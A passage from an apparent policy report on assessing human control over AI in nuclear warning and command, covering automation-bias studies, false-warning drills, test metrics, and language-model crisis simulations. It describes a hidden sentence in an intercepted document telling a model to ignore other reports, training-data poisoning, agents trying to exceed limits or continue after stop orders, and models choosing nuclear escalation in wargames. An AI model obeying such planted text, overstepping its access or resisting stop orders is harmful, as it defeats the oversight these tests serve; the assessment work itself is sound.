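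The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure is hard to accept. The advice was right in roughly half of the cadets' 516 trials, or about 258, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections. The cadets' first answer would have to have been wrong in nearly all of those 258 trials, yet they got 77% of the practice aircraft right. The count very likely includes trials in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, so how often cadets reject correct advice remains unknown.

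Neither experiment could measure how reliance grows over time, because each participant worked with an unfamiliar adviser for ten rounds (the cadets' whole survey took a median of 12 minutes) and had no history of seeing it prove right. The cadets' 8.3% is best read as a starting point, since officers who had watched the same software succeed for five years could do much worse.

#### Two studies of endoscopists

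Medicine offers better evidence on slow change. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI once they had access to it. Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

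The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The fall may have causes other than lost skill. The centres' workload grew sharply, from 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, even though the second figure excludes the first 100 at each centre after the tool arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have greatly affected what they found. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed, so the growths doctors missed may mainly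 have been the less dangerous ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI.

A newer study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, so a modest effect would have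 been hard to detect.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. If so, doctors lose the habit of searching sooner than the ability to search. That would be reassuring for medicine but less so for nuclear command, because if software failed in a crisis, the crew would still be used to having it and would not have months of unaided work in which to recover.

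We don't know whether nuclear crews would lose more skill than endoscopists or less. An endoscopist finds something in about a quarter of patients and so gets constant practice on real cases, while a warning officer may serve an entire career without seeing an attack. But warning officers spend far more of their time in simulators. No published experiment appears to have followed such crews before and after they received AI tools, so the medical studies are more useful for designing a test of these crews than for predicting its result.

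### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The easiest indicator to collect would be the override rate, the share of a machine's outputs that people reject, because computers can log it automatically. But a falling rate can mean either that the machine has improved or that people have stopped checking.

In an invented example, software labels 1,000 tracks and gets 50 wrong. Officers catch 40 of the errors and never reject a correct label, so the override rate is 4%. Five years later, they reject 8 labels in 1,000, or 0.8%. If the software now makes 10 errors, they have still caught 80% of them. If it still makes 50, they have caught 16%. The log would contain 8 rejections in either case, so the falling rate can't distinguish between them. A rising rate is also ambiguous, since the software may have become worse or the officers may have come to distrust it unreasonably.

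Assessors could resolve some of this by finding out later which labels were wrong. For space launches and missile tests, they can usually do so soon enough. But false warnings of a nuclear attack are far too rare to provide a yearly score, so assessors who want to know how crews handle them have to create false warnings as tests.

### Injecting false warnings

Airports have long done something similar. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, without notice, during an ordinary shift. A message then tells the screener that the weapon was fictitious and whether they caught it, and supervisors keep a record of how many each person catches. By making weapons appear more often, the images also keep screeners expecting them. This matters because laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss rare targets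 more often.

The precedent supports the method, though airport screeners face the opposite error. They fail by overlooking a threat, whereas a crew that confirms a false warning has accepted a threat that does not exist. For nuclear crews, a version of the test could run like this:

1. Assessors build a library of cases. The false warnings imitate known kinds of failure, such as exercise data in a live feed, sunlight that a satellite sensor registers as a rocket plume, or a wrong label from the software. The valid ones simulate real launches, some with weak or partial data.
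2. Experienced officers who will not take the test rate the difficulty of each case, so that assessors can match the sets they use in different years. They also confirm that each false warning contains a ground for doubt.
3. Someone outside the crew's chain of command keeps the answers.
4. Technicians load the cases onto a copy of the crew's workstation that has no connection through which an alert could leave the room.
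5. Crews work through a mixture of valid and false warnings at the hours they normally work, including the end of a night shift. They do not know how many are false.
6. Assessors record each decision, how long it took, which data the crew opened and what reasons they gave.
7. The crew learns the answers straight afterwards and discusses the mistakes. Assessors report results by post, since officers who fear for their careers have a reason to cheat.

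The fifth step follows a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists to test AI for nuclear command with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Rested volunteers in a quiet laboratory would probably do better than the people on duty.

Assessors could test for errors of omission by adding a few cases in which the simulated sensors pick up a launch but the software does not label it, then checking whether anyone notices. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error because participants always received advice before they could act.

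The same set-up could help to answer Depp and Scharre's question of whether operators need to see the raw data behind an algorithm's conclusion or only the conclusion itself. Assessors could give half the crews, chosen at random, only the conclusion, and give the rest the data as well. If the crews with the data caught no more false warnings than the others, the data would be of little use in the time available, and the display's designers would need to find a better way of presenting it.

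### When a drill looks real

Someone could mistake a test for an attack. After the 1979 false alarm, NORAD moved its testing to a separate facility. Airports can insert false images into live baggage screening because the worst likely result is an unnecessary bag search. But a false alert that spread beyond a warning centre could send bombers to their runways within minutes, and a rival might detect this and put its own forces on alert.

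Assessors should never inject a false warning into the live system. They should run the test on an isolated copy of it, while a different crew keeps the real watch in another room. Commanders higher up should know when a test is running, and the people being tested should have no working line to those commanders except one for stopping the test.

Isolation makes the result less realistic. Crews at a training workstation know that no missiles are coming and can guess that they are being tested. They will probably check more carefully than usual and confirm a smaller share of false warnings than they would on a real watch. Assessors can still compare one year with another if conditions stay the same. The comparison fails if crews learn to recognise the tests, for instance by noticing that invented tracks are smoother than real ones or by hearing about the cases from colleagues. Assessors would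 have to replace most of the library of cases regularly and keep a small secret set for comparison across years.

A crew might also dismiss a real warning because it looks like a drill. Keeping tests away from the live watch reduces this risk but cannot remove it, since officers carry habits from tests into live duty. After too many false test warnings, they may start to reject everything that looks odd. Military planners would object strongly to this risk, because nuclear forces must also respond to a genuine order based on a genuine warning. Testing each crew only a few times a year would limit the effect, and crews' responses to the valid warnings mixed into the tests would show whether it had occurred.

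### The drill without the machine

Assessors inject a false warning to see whether the crew checks the software. To see whether the crew could manage without the software, assessors switch it off on the isolated copy and present comparable cases with only the raw data and the official fallback procedure.

The two results should be read together. Suppose a crew catches 80% of false warnings without the software but only 55% with it. They still have the skill but don't use it when they have the software, so more training in reading sensor data would not fix the problem. They may need a longer deadline, or a display that makes them look at the data before it shows the label. A crew that catches 55% either way may have lost the skill or never had it, and needs practice.

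The contrast between the Polish and Norwegian studies suggests that assessors should run this drill while the crew is using the software every day, and without a refresher course beforehand. A crew that has had time to readjust will look better than one that loses its software in the middle of a shift. Assessors should also record how long the work takes, because a right answer reached after the decision window has closed should not count as a pass.

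The best baseline is the crew's performance before the software is installed, which assessors cannot measure afterwards. For software already in service, they could borrow the Polish centres' arrangement and switch it off on randomly chosen training days. This would not recover the lost baseline, but it would allow a fair comparison of work with and without the software from then on.

Some tasks, such as merging the feeds from several hundred sensors, cannot be done by hand. For these tasks, the drill should test whether the crew recognises that it no longer has a reliable picture, tells its commanders, and does not fill the gaps with guesses.

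### Separating judgement from willingness to confirm

For each test, assessors should report the share of valid warnings that the crew confirmed (H, for hits) and the share of false warnings that it confirmed (F, for false alarms). Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly to study radar, uses these shares to measure separately how well people distinguish valid warnings from false ones and how ready they are to confirm a warning.

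The theory assumes that each warning leaves the crew with an impression of how genuine it looks. Valid warnings tend to leave stronger impressions than false ones, but the two ranges overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The crew confirms any warning whose impression is above some bar. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the crew cannot tell valid from false at all. Bias, written c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means that the crew leans towards confirming. The formulas are:

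d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.95) is 1.645 because 95% of the area under the curve lies below that point. Shares under one half give negative values.

As an invented example, suppose a crew faces 100 valid and 100 false warnings in the baseline year and the same numbers five years later.

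| | Baseline | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Valid warnings confirmed | 95 | 98 |
| False warnings confirmed | 20 | 45 |
| z(H) | 1.645 | 2.054 |
| z(F) | −0.842 | −0.126 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Bias c | −0.40 | −0.96 |

Both measures have worsened, but most of the rise from 20 to 45 confirmed false warnings comes from the crew's greater readiness to say yes. If only the bar had moved and sensitivity had stayed at 2.49, the crew would have confirmed about 39 false warnings, compared with about 25 if only sensitivity had fallen. This suggests habit or time pressure more than lost skill, and the drill without the machine could help to confirm it.

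d′ and c assume that operators' impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true in practice. If a crew confirms every valid warning, z(H) is infinite, and analysts usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count. Scores based on few cases also vary widely, so whether a fall of 0.31 is more than chance depends on the sample size. Assessors should always publish the raw counts with d′ and c.

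A commander could still honestly report from routine records that this crew and the software were working together better than before. On real duty, most of the software's warnings are valid, say 990 in every 1,000. At the rates in the table, the crew's agreement with the software would rise from about 94% to 97%, and its share of correct decisions from about 95% to 98%. Correct decisions would rise because the few extra valid warnings the crew confirmed would outnumber the extra false ones.

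The officers may not be careless. If the software really has improved, a lower bar for confirming warnings is a sensible way to make fewer mistakes overall. But some mistakes are much worse than others. Hesitating over a valid warning uses up part of the decision window, while confirming a false one could help to start a nuclear war.

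## Measuring the time and the choices left to people

Crews and presidents can judge only the information that reaches them, however good their judgment is. In a hypothetical crisis, software receives 400 reports, discards 380 as noise and ranks the other 20 by how threatening they look. A planning tool then produces 12 possible responses, removes 9 that score badly and displays 3. The president thinks carefully and picks one. Nobody has broken a rule and a human made the final decision, but software had already determined which reports and responses the president saw. If one of the 9 removed responses was to wait for a second sensor, the president would have had to think of it unprompted.

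### Control over what a leader knows

In September 2026, Shanahan warned about AI shaping what commanders believe, which he described as a change in the "information environment". He said advanced AI models increase the familiar danger of automation bias and bring the risk of "epistemic capture", which he called "more insidious and potentially more dangerous".

The term suggests a person who can no longer find out that the machine is wrong. An officer with automation bias might accept a false label even though a radar screen on the next desk contradicts it, and could correct the mistake by checking that screen. But if everything the officer sees has passed through the same system, anything else the officer checks will agree with the false label.

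Leaders may not know that they are in this position, especially if the AI is in systems outside NC3. In his 2025 article, Shanahan wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI, such as chatbots, in assessments that support nuclear options. He added that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more reassuring. It argues that leaders will keep nuclear decisions for themselves and that voters would punish any who did not, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". This is a good argument about launch authority, but it does little to answer Shanahan, because leaders cannot distrust software they do not know about.

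*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) sets out what control would require over decision support systems, which give people information or options but do not formally decide. People must be able to assess whether the software has interpreted the sensor data correctly, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, estimate the real effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. Someone who approves every action without these abilities provides only a "procedural façade of control".

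The main example of time pressure comes from conventional war. Anonymous sources in the Israeli military told +972 Magazine that AI had raised the output of bombing targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. They also said that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they generated, and one source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) notes that Israel denies accusations that it knowingly caused thousands of civilian deaths, partly by using such a system. If the sources are right, commanders created the time pressure. In nuclear warning, much of the pressure comes from the missile's flight time. Assessors cannot change that, but they can find out whether commanders are adding to the pressure.

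The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who knew of no metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3. The four indicators proposed below are meant to fill part of that gap.

### Minutes in the decision window

In a hypothetical 30-minute warning, processing takes 8 minutes and transmitting and executing an order takes 10, which leaves people 12 minutes to decide.

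Assessors can measure the decision window in drills by timing its start directly and calculating its end from separate tests of transmission and execution. They should record the time available at each post, because the president does not get all 12 minutes. If warning officers take 2 minutes and the conferences take 5, the president has 5 left.

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that faster processing would give leaders more time to decide. If AI cuts processing from 8 minutes to 3, leaders would have 17 minutes instead of 12. The gain would matter even more with a 15-minute warning, because processing, transmission and execution would otherwise take 18 minutes and leave no time to decide. The faster software would leave 2 minutes.

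The arithmetic is right, but only if nothing else changes. Amoroso and colleagues argue that people would need extra time to check the AI's output, which could cancel the gain. An officer cannot know from high average accuracy whether a particular warning is one of the rare mistakes. AI can also make errors that human perception would easily avoid, and the reasons for its output are often hard to discover. In the invented budget, 5 minutes of extra checking would use up the gain, and 6 would leave people with less time than before. Planners could also use up the gain, for example by requiring the order 5 minutes earlier so that bombers have longer to get away from their bases.

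| Minutes in a 30-minute warning | Processing | Transmission and execution | Decision window | Extra checking | Left after extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster processing, nothing else changes | 3 | 10 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Faster processing, more checking | 3 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Faster processing, earlier deadline for the order | 3 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

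Amoroso and colleagues show only that the gain could disappear. Officers already check the output of older software, so only the extra checking that AI requires should count against it. Some AI tools might even reduce checking. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. If it works, officers will have fewer false tracks to rule out. Drills with the old and new software would show whether AI adds more checking than it removes.

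Assessors should also record how many of the available minutes people use. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster. For example, new software might increase the time available from 12 minutes to 17, but teams that used 10 minutes before might then use only 6.

The workshop also pointed out that states can gain decision time without AI. A state that ruled out launching before the first detonations would no longer have to decide within an incoming missile's flight time, though it would have to accept that some of its own missiles might not survive. If planners measure decision time in minutes, they can compare AI with alternatives like this before buying it.

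### Evidence that bypassed the AI

For the second indicator, assessors list the evidence the decision-maker has and trace each item to its origin, using the data sources in the register. An item counts as independent if it did not pass through the AI system under assessment. Suppose an officer has four items, and only two of them, a phone call from a radar station and a report from a human source, are independent. The independent share is 50%.

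This share can mislead. If the software adds 16 charts and summaries, the share falls to 2 in 20, or 10%. The officer still has both independent items, though the added material might make the phone call easier to miss. If managers instead remove the line to the radar station and simplify the display, the officer might have two items, one of them independent. The share would still be 50%, but half of the independent evidence would be gone. Assessors should therefore report the number of independent items beside the share.

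Assessors also have to look for dependence between systems. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on shared models removes the variety of thinking that lets people recognise what those models miss. If two agencies summarise their intelligence with the same commercial model, their reports may agree because the model made the same mistake twice. Assessors should record such reports as only partly independent.

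Merging sources can also hide where a claim came from. In the reported case of the Chinese ship, the AI model appears to have combined secret signals intelligence with information from the internet, according to *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Toyo Keizai article relaying CNN's account. A reader of the finished report could not easily have told which parts came from an intercept and which from a web page.

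### Options that nobody saw

To count discarded options, assessors need planning software that logs every option it generates, along with the option's rank, any rule that removed it, and whether a person saw it. In the crisis described at the start of this section, assessors would learn from the log that 9 of the 12 options were discarded without anyone seeing them.

That number means little without a comparison. Human staffs have always discarded options, and a president with 5 minutes cannot read 12 plans. Assessors should find out how many options the staff discarded before they had the software, and above all which ones. Losing the only option that did not involve an attack matters far more than losing eight variants of the same strike. For each drill, the record should show whether the president could still see an option to wait, to raise the alert level without attacking, or to contact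 the other government.

A log also omits any option the software never generated. To find these, assessors could ask a few experienced planners to list options for the same crisis without using the tool, then check which ones are absent from the software's list.

A button marked "show all options" may not lead people to consider more than the options they see first. Amoroso and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. People also tend to stay close to the first suggestion they receive. If a drill includes such a button, assessors should record how often people press it.

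### Recovering the raw data in time

During a drill, an assessor picks one of the software's conclusions, asks the officer for the raw data behind it and starts a clock. Raw data here means sensor readings or original reports that no AI has interpreted. The assessor stops the clock when the officer has found and opened the data and understood it well enough to say whether it supports the conclusion. The officer passes if there is still time to act on the answer.

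In the original time budget, the president needs the last 5 of the 12 minutes, so the officer has at most 7. An officer who takes 6 minutes passes, but would fail if the satellites had detected the attack 5 minutes later. Assessors should therefore report the recovery time, not just whether the officer passed, and compare it with several lengths of warning. Toyo Keizai recounts that, in the case of the Chinese ship, officials established that the intelligence was false only minutes before the operation was due to start. They might not have had that long to check a nuclear warning.

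The data also has to show when it was collected. Agahi writes that a strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. War on the Rocks, apparently describing the same strike, reports allegations that the strike relied on out-of-date data, that an AI algorithm identified the target and that human oversight missed the error. An officer who looked at an old, undated image could have concluded that the algorithm was right.

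### One crisis with and without the aid

The four indicators describe the conditions in which people decide. A paired exercise tests whether the AI aid changes the decision. Assessors give the same crisis to comparable teams, some with the aid and some without it, and compare what the teams do.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, from a Washington think tank, offers a partial precedent. In early 2023 its researchers ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The trial varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. A paired exercise would instead vary whether the players themselves had an AI aid, and could run as follows:

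1. Assessors match teams in pairs by rank, experience and familiarity with AI. They use different teams because a team that faced the same crisis twice would remember it.
2. A coin toss decides which team in each pair gets the aid.
3. Both teams receive the same underlying reports at the same times and have the same deadline.
4. Before the first game, assessors write down the decision they will compare, such as whether the team waits for confirmation from another sensor before recommending a nuclear response.
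5. Observers who do not know the purpose of the exercise record each team's decision.

In an invented result, 30 of 40 teams without the aid wait for confirmation (75%), compared with 18 of 40 teams with it (45%). The difference is 30 percentage points. Because other teams might have behaved differently, assessors need an interval around it. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of teams in each group, the usual approximation is:

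standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[0.75 × 0.25/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40] ≈ 0.104

95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.104, or about 10 to 50 percentage points

If assessors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. The aid probably made teams less willing to wait, but the effect could be modest or very large. (The formula treats the groups as unrelated. An analysis that used the pairs would usually give a somewhat narrower interval.)

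Even this rough answer requires 80 teams, or 320 people if each team has four members. No country has that many officials who would advise a leader in a nuclear crisis, so most players would have to be stand-ins, such as retired officers and staff college students. With only 20 teams and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −11 to 71 points, and assessors could not rule out that the aid had no effect.

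The invented result would show that the aid influenced the teams, but not that it caused harm. The 30-point difference could arise because the aid found real evidence of an attack that the other teams overlooked, which gave its users better grounds for acting sooner. It could also arise because the aid put a confidently worded summary at the top of the screen, which made the same weak evidence look conclusive.

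To distinguish between these explanations, assessors could write two versions of the crisis, one with a real attack and one with a false alarm, and give each to different teams. If the aid reduced waiting only when the attack was real, it would be helping teams to tell the two apart, but if it reduced waiting just as much in the false alarm, it would be pushing them towards a nuclear response whatever the facts. Other teams could receive the aid's findings as a list with no ranking or recommendation. If these teams waited as often as those without the aid, the designers should change the display before the algorithm.

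## Testing the AI components themselves

A paired exercise shows how people decide with one version of an AI aid. The result may no longer hold once the developer updates the software, and nobody could assemble 80 teams again after every update. Assessors can test the software alone far more often, because a computer can run thousands of cases overnight.

Assessors need these tests to interpret measures of human control, although the tests do not measure it themselves. For instance, a retest can show whether operators are overriding the software less often because it has improved.

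### Classifiers, language models and agents

A sensor classifier sorts readings into a fixed list of categories, such as missile, aircraft or sunlight on cloud. Most of its answers are plainly right or wrong, so assessors can count its errors. It is typically weakest in unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper is about conventional weapons, but a warning classifier trained on past launches could fail in the same way if a rival fired a new type of missile.

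A language model turns text into other text, such as a summary of 40 intelligence reports. Its answer to the same question can differ each time, and many of an analyst's questions have no agreed right answer. It may also produce made-up facts in confident language. The Federation of American Scientists recommends measuring how often a model makes up facts when given data similar to what it would handle in service, which may be highly secret.

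An agent is a language model or similar system that can operate other software, so assessors have to examine what it does as well as what it writes. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, gives a possible example in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). If a missile failed at launch, AI could work out whether another could cover the same target and which targets that would leave uncovered. Long places letting AI redesign an attack in this way among the riskier uses of AI, even if it could act only after a president had authorised it.

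### What a change should trigger

Assessors use the register's log of changes to decide when to retest. They need not repeat every test each time. The table gives a possible rule, with invented examples.

| What changed | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The software | A new version of a classifier | The full reference set, known deceptive inputs, and stated confidence |
| Its data | A commercial satellite feed replaces a military one | Cases from the new feed, and stated confidence |
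| Its instructions or settings | Someone adds a sentence to a language model's standing instructions | The same questions, many times over |
| Its surroundings | A rival deploys a new missile | New cases of that kind |
| Its connections or permissions | An agent that could only read a database can now alter it | Limits, stop orders and the whole connected system |

Changes in the surroundings may not appear in the log, because nobody at the warning centre made them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a military AI system can become less accurate after deployment without its operators being able to tell. Assessors should therefore also retest at fixed intervals.

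Putan AI tool to a new use can make its errors more serious, even when the code stays the same. Suppose a maintenance tool predicts when missile parts will fail, and planners start using it to decide which missiles to include in a strike plan. An error that once meant an unnecessary repair could now distort the options that reach a president. The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to require new review, testing and authorisation before a support tool is used for a riskier function like this.

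### A secret reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers. Assessors run the old and new versions of the software on the same cases and compare the results case by case. In an invented example, a classifier gets 1,960 of 2,000 cases right before an update and 1,970 after it. The update corrected all 40 earlier errors but introduced 30 new ones. If 25 of the new errors are missed launches from submarines, the classifier has become worse at detecting the launches that leave people the least time to check a warning.

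The software's developer must not see the test cases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that repeated tuning for one setting can make an AI system fit its test conditions but perform worse elsewhere. A developer who adjusted each version until it passed a known set of cases would raise the scores without necessarily improving the software. Secrecy also rules out sending the cases over the internet to a commercial model, so assessors would need a copy of the model on computers that its developer cannot monitor.

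A fixed set of test cases goes out of date as sensors and weapons change. Assessors should put new cases in a separate batch and report its score separately, because scores from different sets are not comparable.

The test set for a language model could include questions with definite answers, such as which of several reports gives the time of a launch. For questions that require judgement, assessors could check whether the model cites its sources and mentions the report that contradicts the others. They should ask the model each question many times, because a single good answer may be luck.

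### Rare and deceptive inputs

A clean result on rare events proves less than it seems to. Suppose the software raises no false alarm in n independent cases. To find the highest false-alarm rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this, assessors can ask which rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 test cases without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that examines 10,000 tracks a month would raise about 10 false alarms. This estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure for a nuclear attack because nobody has ever recorded one.

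Assessors therefore have to look for failures deliberately. They can change one condition at a time, for example by removing a sensor, lowering the sun or adding a second launch. They can also ask a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to deceive the software. The team might imitate a missile's heat signature to fool a classifier, or hide a sentence in an intercepted document telling a language model to ignore all other reports. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that an attacker could tamper with training data to plant a hidden weakness. An ordinary reference set would almost certainly miss a weakness that appeared only in response to one particular signal.

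Red teams improve with practice, so an increase in successful attacks from one assessment to the next may not mean the software has become worse. Rerunning the old attacks on every new version gives a fairer comparison, and the team can spend the rest of its time looking for new attacks.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Many AI tools attach a probability to each output. To check these probabilities, assessors group outputs with similar probabilities and count how many in each group were correct. The table shows a made-up example.

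| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 80% | 300 | 231 | 77% |
| 99% | 500 | 460 | 92% |

The software's average confidence is 85.5%, and its outputs are correct 81.1% of the time. The gap is wider for outputs with 99% confidence, which are wrong in 8% of cases instead of the expected 1%. A crew short of time is least likely to question these outputs.

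A classifier's confidence can be accurate in a test and still mislead in service, where hostile launches may be much rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of hostile launches and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If half of the test cases are hostile launches, 99% of its warnings are right. If only 1 track in 1,000 is a hostile launch, then 1,000 tracks produce about 1 correct warning and 10 false ones, so about 9% of the warnings are right. In peacetime, hostile launches would be rarer still, and so would correct warnings as a share of the total. Assessors should report how often a warning would be right for the mix of cases the software will meet in service, not just the mix in the test.

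### Limits, stop orders and connections

Assessors can test whether an agent keeps to its limits by giving it tasks that would be easier if it broke a rule. They might leave a password in a file, or put useful data in a database that the agent has no permission to open. In other runs, they give a stop order halfway through and record everything the agent does afterwards. These tests have to run on an isolated copy of the system.

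Assessors should count an agent's attempts to exceed its limits separately from its successes. Suppose one version tries in 4 of 500 runs and the next version in 40, and access controls block every attempt. A record of breaches would show zero for both versions, though the organisation depends far more on those controls with the second. Because an agent may try to exceed its limits, a stop order should cut off its access from outside and not merely instruct it to stop.

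Components that pass their own tests can still fail together. In a hypothetical chain, a classifier gives a 60% chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher. A language model summarises this as "launcher probably present". A planning agent, whose format has no field for uncertainty, then lists the launcher as a target. Each component has worked roughly as intended. Assessors could find such failures by inserting an error at the start of the chain and recording how far it travels and what stops it. If only the crew can stop it, the false-warning drills show how often they do.

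### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models by putting them in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each day every country chose from 27 actions ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. All five models showed some form of escalation, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

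Those models are now several generations old, but *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused part of the design with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the setting that controls the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to consider ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from ten runs per setting with one model in the neutral scenario, so it cannot support much optimism about other systems. It does show why a change of instructions should trigger a retest, since deleting those added words can more than double the score.

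#### Payne's 21 games

In the most prominent recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

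According to King's College London, 95% of the games saw the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 changed most with the circumstances, using tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testers who had tried only open-ended crises would have thought it restrained. (Payne cautions that the deadline came as part of the scenario, so he cannot fully separate its effect from the rest of the story.)

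Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose it in one, a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, fairly criticises this rule because it could only make actions more severe. The rule applied to 5–15% of nuclear-level actions, raised them by one to three steps, and took effect 46 times. Payne says in his main text that both of GPT-5.2's wars were accidental, but his footnotes record them as the model's choice. Assessors who run such games should log what the software selected separately from what happened next.

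Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human conflict. They argue that wargames are useful because they reveal how people reason under pressure, which a game without people cannot do. They also think the escalation is unsurprising, because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. They accept that this explanation is uncertain, and nobody appears to have tested it by changing a model's training data.

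#### Single questions asked many times

No exact replication of Payne's games appears to exist. In the largest related study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models. They varied the wording and the country the model advised, asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, though the models threatened it in 8% to 22%.

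This result looks far more restrained than Payne's partly because it is measured per decision, while Payne's is measured per game. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The designs also differ, because Jensen and colleagues asked isolated questions while Payne's models faced an opponent that retaliated.

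The answers were also unstable, which is the more useful finding for assessors. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, the models gave nuclear answers 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, as the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

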